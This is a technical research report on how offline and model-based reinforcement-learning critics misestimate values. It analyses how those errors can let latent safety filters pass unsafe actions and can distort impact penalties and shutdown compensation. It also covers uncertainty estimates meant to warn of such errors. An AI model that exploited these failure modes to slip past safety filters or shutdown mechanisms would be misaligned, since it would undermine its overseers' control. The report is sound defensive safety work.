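These papers study agents that maximise reward. The consequences below for safety mechanisms are this report's own analysis.

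*The bound does not extend to imagined states.* The lack of training data there is only part of the reason. With B in the loss, the penalty depends on the differences between a state's Q-values, not on their overall level. If every Q-value in a state rises by 5, A and B both rise by 5 and the penalty stays the same. Only the squared term constrains the level, and computing it for a state requires a recorded transition from that state.

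When a world model predicts a new state, a CQL network may still assign higher values to actions like the operator's. But nothing in its training makes its estimate of the state's overall value pessimistic. A latent safety filter needs a pessimistic estimate because it compares the state's value with a threshold. Leaving out B lowers values overall, but it does so directly only at recorded states, and whether the effect spreads to imagined states depends on the network.

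A theorem by Shimizu and colleagues bounds the Q-value for every state and action to within an error ε in environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. But it assumes that the critic's error for actions near the data is at most ε in every state, which is what a developer would want to establish for an imagined state. A method called COMBO applies a CQL-style penalty to states that a model generates.

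*A cost critic needs the opposite sign.* As with PARS, this is because a low predicted risk means safe. Suppose a sideways push has a true risk of 0.6 but is missing from the data, and an ordinary critic predicts 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would correctly block the push. CQL in its original form might lower the prediction to 0.05, and the filter would allow it. The penalty must therefore raise the predicted risk of unsupported actions, as it does in conservative safety critics.

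With the sign reversed, the second theorem means that the critic overestimates the policy's *average* risk, but it can still underestimate the risk of a particular action. In the lifting example with α = 0.05, the reversed penalty raises the predicted risk of the low lift by 0.2 and lowers that of the high lift by 0.022. If the high lift ends the attempt and has a true risk of 0.11, the critic predicts about 0.088, and the filter passes an action it should have blocked. The version without B avoids this at recorded states but causes more false alarms.

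The theorems, as stated, also don't cover two safety equations. The proofs are for discounted sums, but the basic equation for the probability of failure has no discount factor, and latent safety filters use the worst margin instead of a sum. These filters give high values to safe states, so the CQL penalty keeps its original sign, but using CQL this way still requires a separate proof for the worst-margin equation.

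The difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. Suppose that in attainable utility preservation (AUP) the true value of doing nothing is 8 and the true value of acting is 5, so the penalty should be 3. The log comes from a robot that rarely stood still, so CQL lowers its estimate for doing nothing to 5. Its estimate for acting stays at 5. Both estimates are valid lower bounds, but the penalty has fallen from 3 to 0.

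The error can also go the other way. If acting is the rarer choice and CQL lowers its value from 5 to 2, the penalty rises to 6. In general, if the critic underestimates the value of doing nothing by x and the value of acting by y, the difference is off by x − y, which can be positive or negative even when neither x nor y is negative.

CQL makes such distortions likely because it changes differences between actions by design. The CQL paper proves that, for a large enough α, the method widens the gap between the average value of recorded actions and that of penalised ones. This protects a policy from being drawn to unsupported actions. But AUP's penalty is itself a gap between the values of two actions, so under CQL its size depends partly on how often the operator happened to stand still in the recorded data.

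A cautious version of AUP would need a lower and an upper bound for each value. If doing nothing is worth between 5 and 9 and acting between 4 and 5, the difference is at most 9 − 4 = 5, which AUP could use as its penalty. This penalty would be 2 too high in this example, but the agent could not avoid it through a critic's error. A second critic with CQL's penalty reversed might supply the upper bounds, ideally without B so that they hold for individual actions. The compensation for shutdown has the same problem because it is also a difference between two estimated values. Increasing the compensation is not a cautious choice either, because it would reward the agent for being shut down.

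### Where pessimism is a sensible default

CQL was made for unseen actions in familiar states, and none of this counts against it there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and the other surveys treat pessimism in that setting as normal practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* argues that when the log is fixed, optimism leads an agent to choose poorly supported actions with confidence and fail on deployment. It also acknowledges that a pessimistic policy will avoid some regions where the true value is high. *A Tutorial* says that learners often require pessimism when the data cover only some state-action pairs, though it mentions normalising the network's features and periodically resetting the network as possible replacements.

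An experiment by Shimizu and colleagues shows how much the penalty can matter. On a dataset of half-trained and expert HalfCheetah runs, their method scored 98.8. The score fell to 13.4 when they removed the penalty by setting α to zero, and to 48.6 when they replaced it with layer normalisation. In one of the large mazes, removing the penalty made no clear difference (62.6 without it and 60.0 with it). Policy training there also included a term that kept the policy close to the recorded actions, so the penalty had less to prevent.

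The CQL paper also compared the values that critics assign to recorded and random actions in the same recorded states. On expert Hopper data, BEAR's critic on average gave the best random action a higher value than the recorded one, and the gap grew during training. CQL's critic generally ranked the recorded action higher, which would help a filter that falls back on the highest-scoring action.

Pessimism also suits a failure critic because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. A CQL-style penalty with the right sign makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely, even when the true risk of the unseen action is unknown. This reasoning requires a fallback that is well represented in the data, such as stopping or lifting the cup high. If every available action is unfamiliar, a pessimistic critic gives them all poor scores, and their ranking may be unreliable.

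## Experiments with model-generated and edited states

CQL leaves a critic's values for imagined states largely unconstrained. Other researchers have trained critics directly on such states, or edited one detail of a real state and recorded how the critic's prediction changed. Most of these experiments measure the agent's performance, and only a few examine the critic's values.

### Learning from states that cannot exist

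In Dyna, a family of reinforcement learning methods, an agent learns a model of its environment as it acts and uses the model to generate extra training data. These methods often fail when the model is slightly wrong. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) traces some of these failures to bootstrapping. The model may predict a state that the agent can never reach, such as a gripper inside a vase. Experience never corrects the critic's value for that state, and a training target that includes this value passes the error to a real state. The paper's *hallucinated value hypothesis* is that an agent learns a worse policy when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

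One study compared four variants of Dyna. The model predicts either the next state or a possible previous state. An update either bootstraps after one step or adds up several rewards first.

| Variant | State that the update changes | State whose value the target uses |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, one step | Latest state of the run, usually simulated | The simulated state after it |
| Forwards, several steps | Real state at the start of the run | Simulated state at the end of the run |
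| Backwards, one step | A simulated earlier state | The state after it, often simulated too |
| Backwards, several steps | A simulated earlier state | The real state where the run began |

Only the last variant always avoids bootstrapping from a simulated state. The one-step backwards variant also avoids it if every run stops after a single step, so the researchers tested that version too.

The main test was Borderworld, a 42 × 42 grid with a reward of 1 at a central goal and a border of cells that the agent can't enter. The agent's model had one flaw. It predicted that moves near the edge led into the border. All initial values were set to 1. For example, if γ = 0.9, a cell 20 moves from the goal has a true value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. If the model predicts that going west from that cell leads into the border, the target for going west is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent prefers walking into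 the border to heading for the goal.

The three variants that could bootstrap from border cells soon stopped improving, even though planning was slowly lowering the false values in the border in two of them. The remaining two variants collected much more reward.

The researchers built Borderworld to produce this failure, so they also ran three standard tasks, using models they trained on 100,000 recorded steps. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three variants did worse than plain Q-learning, which uses no simulated data. In Cartpole, only the forwards variant with several steps did worse than Q-learning. The backwards variant with several steps did best in all three tasks, and it kept its advantage in Catcher and Puddleworld when the researchers kept training the model while the agent acted. One possible reason is that a falsely low value keeps the agent away from the states where new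 data would correct the model.

The benchmark results are less clear evidence than the Borderworld results, because backwards updates over several steps also spread reward information faster. The version that stops after one backwards step lacks this benefit. It performed well in Catcher and Cartpole but worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, where fast spreading matters, so avoiding hallucinated values was not enough by itself to ensure good performance.

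### Accurate models and short simulated runs

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that a better world model can make the problem worse. The methods they studied train a world model on a fixed log, start simulated runs from recorded states, and train a critic and a policy on the results. Each run stops after a small number of steps, k, because prediction errors build up. Most of these methods also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model seems uncertain.

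Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, with their method, RAVL. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 108 | 85 | 102 | 109 |
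| Hopper, half-trained | 107 | 17 | 91 | 102 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 113 | 6 | 110 | 107 |
| Walker2d, half-trained and expert | 115 | 8 | 116 | 104 |

With the true dynamics, there is no uncertainty and so no penalty. Any method that only adds an uncertainty penalty to the same basic procedure therefore collapses as MOBILE does.

The cause is the cut-off after k steps. Suppose that every run starts at position 0, the arm moves at most one centimetre per step, and k is 3. The arm can reach position 3 only on the last step, so the training data include a move from 2 to 3 but no move from 3. The target for position 2 uses the value of position 3, which never has a target of its own. If the critic starts with a value of 5 there, then with γ = 0.9 and no rewards it learns 4.5 at position 2, 4.05 at position 1 and 3.65 at position 0. In a network, the feedback loop called self-excitation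 can push these values higher.

Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at step k but none can reach it sooner. The problem these states pose closely resembles that of unseen actions in a fixed log.

They confirmed this in a toy environment where a point moves around a plane and each action is added to its position. The full task lasts 30 steps, but the training runs lasted 10 and used an exact model. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, then fell as the policy began to head toward states without data. From about round 160 it reached edge-of-reach states, and Q-values grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the reward.

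In a further run, the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. Learning then succeeded, although these states made up only 0.4% of the states in training. This is strong evidence about the cause, because the model, the run length and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. The evidence from the robot benchmarks is less direct. False rewards could explain how large the Q-values grew there only if the model predicted rewards of around 10⁸, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10.

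RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their predictions in each target. In the toy environment, the critics' predictions differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so the lowest prediction was pessimistic at those states. In the CQL experiments on fixed logs, taking the lowest of several critics' predictions did not reliably stop overestimation. Unlike those experiments, RAVL adds a term that keeps the critics from becoming too similar, and its simulated data contain the policy's own actions, so the predictions differ mostly because of unfamiliar states rather than unfamiliar actions. Sims and colleagues note that the world models for these benchmarks are very accurate. Errors in a less accurate model would need a separate remedy.

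They did not test safety critics, but the problem could affect latent safety filters. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, stop imagined runs after 25 steps in their driving task. The safety equation would keep values from exploding, because it never lets a state's value exceed that state's margin, but it would not prevent unsafe states from appearing safe. Suppose an arm has a margin of 0.3 now but can't avoid hitting the vase on the next step, so its true value is −0.2. If the next state is edge-of-reach and has an untrained value of 5, the equation gives min(0.3, 5) = 0.3, and the arm appears safe.

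### Penalising values on generated data

COMBO extends CQL's penalty to states that a world model generates. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, wanted a method that does not need to estimate the model's uncertainty, since they found such estimates unreliable. As in CQL, the loss is a penalty, β · (A − B), plus half the average squared gap between predictions and targets. The difference lies in the data that each part covers:

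- A is the average Q-value of the states and actions that the policy visits *in the world model*.
- B is the average Q-value of the recorded states and actions.
- The squared term uses a mixture of data, with a fraction f from the log and the rest from the model.

Unlike CQL's penalty, this one grows if every Q-value in an imagined state rises, because A rises and B does not. The squared term also gives imagined states a target based on the model's predicted reward and next state, so the target is only as accurate as those predictions.

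For a table of values, the solution is

Q = target − β · (ρ − d) / [ f · d + (1 − f) · ρ ]

In this formula, ρ is a state-action pair's share of the policy's simulated runs, and d is its share of the log. The formula assumes that the simulated training data come from the same policy. With f = 0.5, a pair that occurs only in simulation gets a value 2β below its target. A pair that makes up 10% of the simulated data and 2% of the log gets a value 1.33β below. A pair with equal shares has no deduction, and one that occurs only in the log gets a value 2β above its target.

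Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough β, the critic does not overestimate the policy's value on average over the task's starting states. This is weaker than CQL's theorem, which gives a bound for each recorded state, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COMBO may overestimate the values of recorded states. Their theorem also does not bound the value of any particular imagined state, and a filter would need such a bound to judge a single predicted outcome.

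A second result is that, under further assumptions, the learned policy does at worst slightly less well than the policy that collected the data. The possible shortfall grows with sampling error and the world model's error, and shrinks with a larger β. Sims and colleagues object that the theory assumes full-length simulated runs, whereas in practice the runs are short. They conclude that COMBO, too, will fail as models improve. Their experiment with true dynamics doesn't establish this, because COMBO's penalty depends on how the simulated data differ from the logged data and so remains even when the model is perfect.

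COMBO did best on tasks that required new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took logs of robots doing one task and replaced the rewards with those for another task, so that a runner had to jump, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, and an arm that had opened a door had to close it.

| New task | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (return) | 5,309 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 741 |
| Run at an angle (return) | 2,777 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,473 |
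| Close the door (success rate) | 98% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

MOPO and MOReL also use a world model but rely on uncertainty estimates. When the arm had to open the door using only camera images and expert data, COMBO succeeded 97% of the time and every other method failed every time. On 12 standard datasets, COMBO's score was the best or within a point of the best on nine. Newer methods have overtaken it on several of these datasets. On data from a half-trained HalfCheetah agent, for example, COMBO scored 54 and RAVL scored 79.

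These scores show that training on penalised imagined states can produce good policies, but not that the values are accurate.

### Changing one detail of a state

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, examined a critic's values directly. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The researchers edited recorded game states, ranked the edited versions as an expert would, and counted how often the critic's values matched that ranking.

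A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. The experiment therefore used four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both was expected to have the highest value.

| Test | Expected result | Share of cases that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest value with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 96% of 3,483 |
| Iron | Highest value with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 88% of 6,567 |
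| Plant | Higher value for a ripe plant than an unripe one | 99% of 1,883 |
| Water | Visible water adds most when health and water reserves are both low | 82% of 9,473 |
| Food | The same for a visible cow and food reserves | 83% of 9,692 |
| Inventory | Items from late in the game lower the value of early and late scenes alike | 89% of 10,000 |

Random values would pass the diamond test about 25% of the time and the plant test 50%, so the critic had clearly learned something about the rules. But in the diamond, iron and plant tests, the state expected to score highest was always the real one, which the researchers had taken from just before a successful collection. A critic that lowered its value after almost any edit would also pass these tests.

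The agent has no memory of the rewards it has already collected, and the inventory test showed that its critic uses the agent's inventory as a sign of progress. This shortcut works in normal play because more items usually mean fewer remaining rewards, but it fails when the inventory is edited. When the researchers added wood, stone and pickaxes to an empty inventory, the predicted value generally fell, although the agent had not yet earned the rewards for obtaining those items. Similarly, the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value if the agent has the wooden pickaxe it needs to collect the stone.

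The tests do not establish how accurate these values are. The values can rank states correctly even if all of them are inaccurate, and a fixed policy may actually perform worse in an edited state that confuses it. Researchers could measure the error by running the game from each edited state.

Compensation for shutdown similarly depends on estimating the value the present state would have if no one had pressed the button. If people usually press the button late in a task, a critic might associate an unpressed button with a large remaining reward and so overestimate the value of continuing to run.

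The Crafter agent also shows how a predicted value can make an agent end its own run. Once few rewards remain, an agent that keeps playing mostly loses health, while walking into lava ends the game without a penalty. The agent ended 69% of its games in lava, and its predicted value was negative just before 72% of these deaths. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour.

### Robust training and the value of rejected actions

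Small changes to an image can make an agent choose a different action. Adversarially robust training reduces this risk by penalising a critic if any change of size up to ε could alter its top-ranked action. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this training damages the critic's values for actions the agent does not take. These are counterfactual actions in real states, so the results do not directly concern edited states.

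Korkmaz first proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In one example, ε = 0.05 and two states are a distance of 1 apart. The two actions are worth 0.005 and 0 in the first state, and 0.8 and 1 in the second. A linear critic with these correct values switches its preferred action after a change of only 0.024 to the first state, which is less than ε, so it is not robust. A critic that predicts 0.8 and 0.7 for the first state is robust and still picks the right action, but its estimate of that action's value is 160 times the true value.

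Another proof shows that robust training can reorder the actions other than the best one. For example, if three actions are worth 1, 0.12 and 0.09, the training loss can be lower for a critic that predicts 1.2, 0.096 and 0.108. This critic still ranks the best action first but reverses the order of the other two.

Korkmaz then tested trained agents on Atari games by forcing them to take their second-ranked or lowest-ranked action in some states. If the ranking is accurate, the second-ranked action should lower the score slightly and the lowest-ranked one should lower it a lot. *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in the game RoadRunner, the second-ranked action greatly reduced the score of an agent trained with RADIAL, a robust method, but only mildly reduced the standard agent's. The lowest-ranked action did less harm to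 the robust agent than to the standard one. Korkmaz reports that two other robust methods also produced inaccurate rankings.

The result for second-ranked actions may instead reflect the robust agent being worse at recovering from a forced mistake. That would not explain why its lowest-ranked action did less harm, so the result for lowest-ranked actions is better evidence of a faulty ranking. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) could suffer from such errors because doing nothing is often not the agent's top-ranked action. A developer who makes a critic robust to small input changes should therefore recheck its values for actions other than the top-ranked one.

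### How often world models hallucinate

An experimenter knows exactly what an edit has changed. A safety mechanism that relies on a world model has no such knowledge, because the model may misrepresent the scene or predict the wrong outcome. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks. They use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and distinguish three kinds:

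- *Perceptual.* The model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. It may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- *Ignored actions.* The predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- *Diverging scenes.* The model predicts something physically impossible, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

Diverging scenes can produce the impossible states described by the hallucinated value hypothesis. The other two kinds can mislead a mechanism even if its critic is accurate. After a perceptual hallucination, the critic may receive a familiar state from a different maze and value it correctly for that maze. A check for unfamiliar inputs would then miss the error. If the model ignores actions, a version of AUP that simulates delayed effects would predict the same future for acting and for doing nothing, so it would apply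 no penalty.

How often a model hallucinates depends on the tasks and on the threshold for counting an error. On ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang's base model scored 12.4 decibels lower than a method that repeats the last video frame, which means its squared pixel error was about 17 times as large. Giving the model the wrong actions raised its one-step error by only 12%, and the researchers count actions as ignored when the increase is below 10%.

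Retraining on fifty real runs per new task largely repaired the predictions. With runs by human players, the model did 3.9 decibels better than repeating the last frame. With runs of random actions, it did 11.3 decibels worse than that baseline when only the part that predicts the next state was retrained, but 2.7 decibels better when the image encoder and decoder were retrained too. Most of the error on new tasks therefore came from how the model represented the scene.

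Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. The second measures how much a prediction still changes in the later steps of its computation, and the third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. Across 9,000 held-out sequences from familiar tasks, each signal correlated with the size of the prediction error at about 0.8.

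They then checked how well each signal identifies tasks where the model fails, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Shift during computation | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Difference between seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from the nearest training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |

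The signals worked well, but for diverging scenes the amount of motion was almost as informative. Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination mainly to gaps in the training data. The improvement from new data supports this, but distance from the training data, the table's most direct measure of these gaps, was a weaker predictor than their signals. They tested only simulated tasks and a fairly small model, and they measured errors in predicted images and latent states, not in a critic's values.

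In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a world model to output a doubt score with each prediction, based on how much evidence it has for that combination of state and action. In a test with 20 actual falls by a simulated robot, the score crossed an alarm threshold before every fall. The spread of the model's predictions, a common measure of uncertainty, triggered no alarm for any of them. In a navigation task, an agent that acted on the doubt score reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

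The method also uses doubt when it trains the critic:

Target = r + γ · [ (1 − λτ) · V(s′) + λτ · (target at s′) ]

Here τ is the trust in the predicted step and equals 1 when doubt is at its minimum. The constant λ sets how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined run. With λ = 0.95 and full trust, 95% of the weight goes to the rest of the run and 5% to the critic's value for the next state. If trust falls to 0.2, the critic's share rises to 81%.

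This limits the effect of later errors in the run, but it relies more on the critic at s′, the state the doubtful step just produced. If s′ is impossible, its value may be hallucinated. Wen and colleagues prove a bound on the target's error, but they assume that the critic's values are already correct. When the agent chooses actions, their method replaces the untrusted share with zero instead, so a high value for a doubtful state can't make a plan look good. A critic that predicts the risk of failure would need a high replacement value.

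## Tests of uncertainty estimates as a warning of critic error

Wen and colleagues' doubt score warns of errors in a world model, and researchers have tried several ways to add a similar warning to critics. Most measure how much several networks disagree. High disagreement is a good reason to distrust a value, but networks can also agree on a wrong answer, so low disagreement is a much weaker reason for trust.

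### What a warning has to measure

A warning of critic error has to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. Returns also vary by chance, and this *aleatoric*, or irreducible, uncertainty remains however much data the critic has. Suppose a nudge breaks a vase one time in five. After only three recorded nudges, the average return is still in doubt, and more nudges would settle it. After ten thousand, a critic can predict the average almost exactly, although nobody can predict whether the next nudge will break the vase. That remaining randomness is not critic error, because a Q-value is an average.

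A large log does not always remove uncertainty about a critic's estimates, because a careful operator may never try the actions being evaluated. Checking whether the current state and action are familiar is also not enough. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) distinguishes "myopic" uncertainty, which concerns only the present input, from uncertainty about the value, which also depends on what the policy will do later.

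### Five critics that agree

The most common method is an ensemble of critics that start from different random weights. Where there are data, training pulls their predictions together. Elsewhere, each prediction still depends partly on the critic's starting weights, so the predictions should differ. A cautious mechanism can then replace the average prediction with a lower one:

Cautious value = mean − k × standard deviation

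Suppose five critics value an untried sideways push at 3, −2, 1, 4 and −1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.3, so with k = 2 the cautious value (the mean minus k standard deviations) is about −3.6. A safety filter that requires a positive cautious value would block the push, although the mean is positive.

Now suppose the critics predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and the true value is −1. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.063, so the cautious value is about 1.87 and the filter allows the push. It would also allow the push if it used the lowest prediction, 1.9. k would have to be about 47 to bring the cautious value down to −1, and the filter would then block almost every action on which the critics differ even slightly.

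Critics can agree on a wrong value because they learn from the same data. Some methods give each critic a different random weighting of the log, but if no recorded nudge broke the vase, every critic will still learn that nudges are harmless.

Critics with the same architecture also tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained ten networks on a one-dimensional problem whose data lay in three narrow clusters. Between the clusters, the networks' predictions were inaccurate but very close to one another.

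Bootstrapping can also remove disagreement. In SAC-N, a widely used ensemble method, all critics share one target, which uses the lowest of their predictions for the next action. Suppose five critics value an unrecorded next action at 4, 1, −2, 6 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, separate targets for the recorded action before it would be 3.6, 0.9, −1.8, 5.4 and 0.9, and the critics would still disagree. With the shared minimum, all five targets are −1.8. The critics then agree on a pessimistic value, even though it depends on a guess about an unrecorded action.

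*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that training towards a shared target can, in the extreme, make all the predictions identical. It recommends countermeasures such as stopping early or adding a fixed source of variation.

### Random priors

One way to make critics disagree on unrecorded actions is to give each a fixed random prior. Each critic's prediction is then the sum of a trainable network f and a random network g that never changes. Suppose the target for a recorded action is 0.9. A critic whose g outputs 0.5 learns f = 0.4, and a critic whose g outputs −0.7 learns f = 1.6, so both predict 0.9. For an unrecorded action, g has some other value and f has not been trained to cancel it, so the critics' predictions should spread out.

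Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this often fails with the usual choice of g, a random ReLU network. Over the range of their one-dimensional problem, these networks were almost straight lines. Once f had cancelled such a line at the three clusters, it had largely cancelled it between them too, so the critics agreed in the gaps. The researchers replaced g with a sum of random cosine waves, whose *length scale* sets how quickly they rise and fall. With these priors, the uncertainty increased farther from the data.

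The next test used eight standard regression datasets. In each, the points were sorted by one input variable and the middle third was kept out of training. One score measures how well the uncertainty separates familiar points from unfamiliar points with large errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is the correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error, with the error estimated using a network trained on the full dataset.

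| Method | Detecting unfamiliar points with large errors | Correlation with size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with random weightings of the data | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| ReLU priors | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar points, but the plain ensemble's uncertainty corresponded more closely to the size of the errors. The cautious value above relies on this correspondence because it subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty to allow for possible error. One likely reason for the weak correlation is that training the priors and their corrections did not use the correct outputs, so the resulting uncertainty can reflect where the data lie but not how the true function behaves where data are missing. On the one-dimensional problem, where the true function was about as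 smooth as the priors assumed, cosine priors raised the correlation from 0.41 to as much as 0.68.

Priors cause a further problem in critics, because the bootstrapped target also contains a prior. In effect, the trainable network learns from the reward

r + γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The two g terms are random noise, and bootstrapping spreads this noise to other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore use three networks. One learns values from the real reward alone, another learns to cancel the prior on recorded actions, and a third predicts how much uncancelled prior the policy will encounter later.

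To test the resulting values, they froze a half-trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart and trained only the critics, for two million steps. They then compared the predicted values of 120 states, some common under the policy and some very rare, with average returns over 16 simulated runs from each state. The uncertainty was nearly the same in every state with ordinary bootstrapping, but with the three networks it was low in common states and high in rare ones, and it correlated better with the actual error. In a second task, with a simulated runner, the improvement appeared only for the longer length scales.

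The predicted values were still poor in some rarely visited regions, and the correct value could lie more than one standard deviation from the prediction. Diaz-Bone and colleagues designed the method for exploration, where high uncertainty attracts the agent and the new data then correct the value. A safety filter could use that uncertainty to reject an action and fall back on a familiar one. Compensating an agent for shutdown requires an accurate value, so knowing that the critic's estimate is unreliable would not be enough.

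### One network instead of many

Training dozens of critics takes a lot of compute, so some methods try to get the same information from a single trained network. Random network distillation (RND) trains a network u to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network g on the recorded data. If u's output differs from g's on a new input, the input is probably unfamiliar. But this uncertainty estimate is myopic, because it ignores uncertainty about the states that would follow.

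Zanger and colleagues' method, universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), extends the idea to values. It treats g as if it were a correct value function and works out the reward that would make it correct:

Synthetic reward = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

The network u then learns from this reward by bootstrapping, like an ordinary critic. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u ends up equal to g. Otherwise, u bootstraps from its own untrained predictions wherever the policy goes outside the data, and the resulting gap between u and g passes back to earlier states. The squared gap measures uncertainty.

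Suppose the moves from A to B and from B to C are in the log, but at C the policy takes an unrecorded action. With γ = 0.9 and arbitrary starting numbers:

| Position | g | Synthetic reward | u | u − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, unrecorded action | 2.0 | Not available | −1.0 (untrained) | −3.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.9 × 2.0 = −1.4 | −1.4 + 0.9 × (−1.0) = −2.3 | −2.7 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 0.64 + 0.9 × (−2.3) = −1.43 | −2.43 |

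UVU therefore gives a large uncertainty at A, whereas RND would find the move from A entirely familiar.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, half the expected squared gap equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained critics. Each critic in the theorem bootstraps from its own predictions, unlike those in SAC-N. For ensembles of finite size, a UVU network with M separate outputs matches an ensemble of M + 1 critics.

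The theorem relates UVU to an ensemble, not to the true error. The ensemble's variance depends on which states and actions are in the log, where they led, and what the policy does next, but not on the rewards. UVU's training does not use the real reward either, so both methods share this limit. In this idealised setting, the five critics would therefore disagree by the same amount about the sideways push whether its true value was 2 or −1.

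The main experiment used a grid world with four coloured doors, in which the agent had to open the door of a given colour. The data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. To improve on those failures, a learner has to take actions that the data do not cover. At the start of each attempt, the agent could reject some colours and then had to try one of the others. The table gives the average return when the agent rejected the tasks with the most uncertain values. The ensembles had fixed random priors.

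| Method | Smallest grids | Largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added uncertainty prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the largest ensemble with much less computation. Plain RND did worse than random rejection. Most combinations of task and grid were in the data, so the familiarity of the starting situation was a poor predictor of whether the agent would succeed.

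The results are good evidence that value uncertainty can identify tasks to avoid. But the agent only had to rank the tasks available in one situation, whereas a filter has to compare the uncertainty with a fixed threshold. The experiment also did not measure how far the estimated values were from the actual returns.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses another single-network method, the epinet. This network takes one or more random numbers as an extra input, and each draw produces a different set of Q-values, as a different critic would. A fixed random prior again provides the initial variation.

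The paper also changes how the learner uses the variation. Suppose one critic assigns 5 to lifting and 1 to pushing, and another assigns 1 to lifting and 5 to pushing. Both assign 3 to a policy that chooses each action half the time. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately, so it values this policy at 1, lower than either critic does. The paper's preferred method accounts for how the values of different actions vary together, which avoids some of this excess pessimism.

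With 1,000 recorded steps of a simulated moon landing, SAC-N scored 69, where 100 is the score of a reference policy. The new method scored 97 with either an ensemble or an epinet. With 100,000 steps, SAC-N scored 98 and the other versions scored between 104 and 107. The improvement therefore came mostly from how the method uses uncertainty, and the epinet mainly saved computation. These scores again measure how well the policies perform, not how accurate the critics are.

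### Disagreement before a failure

The most relevant question for a safety mechanism is whether critics disagree before something goes wrong. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) offer some direct evidence in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They first trained a safety policy in a simulator, then let a second policy learn to reach goals. The safety policy took over whenever its critics predicted that returning to a safe region would take too long.

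The ensemble had five critics, which trained on the same batches of data but started from different weights. Each critic predicted 25 points of the distribution of outcomes instead of only the average. The spread within one critic's predictions therefore represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between critics represents epistemic uncertainty. The switching rule used the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, not the disagreement between critics.

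In a task where a cart has to move to a given position while balancing a pole, the best version made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 steps, and none in some runs. In a drone task, the maximum was 7 mistakes in a million steps. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes in both tasks, though it reached the cart's goals 98% of the time, compared with about 70% for the safer method. The number of mistakes depended heavily on the safety policy. Of the four policies trained for the cart, one led to no mistakes in any of three runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

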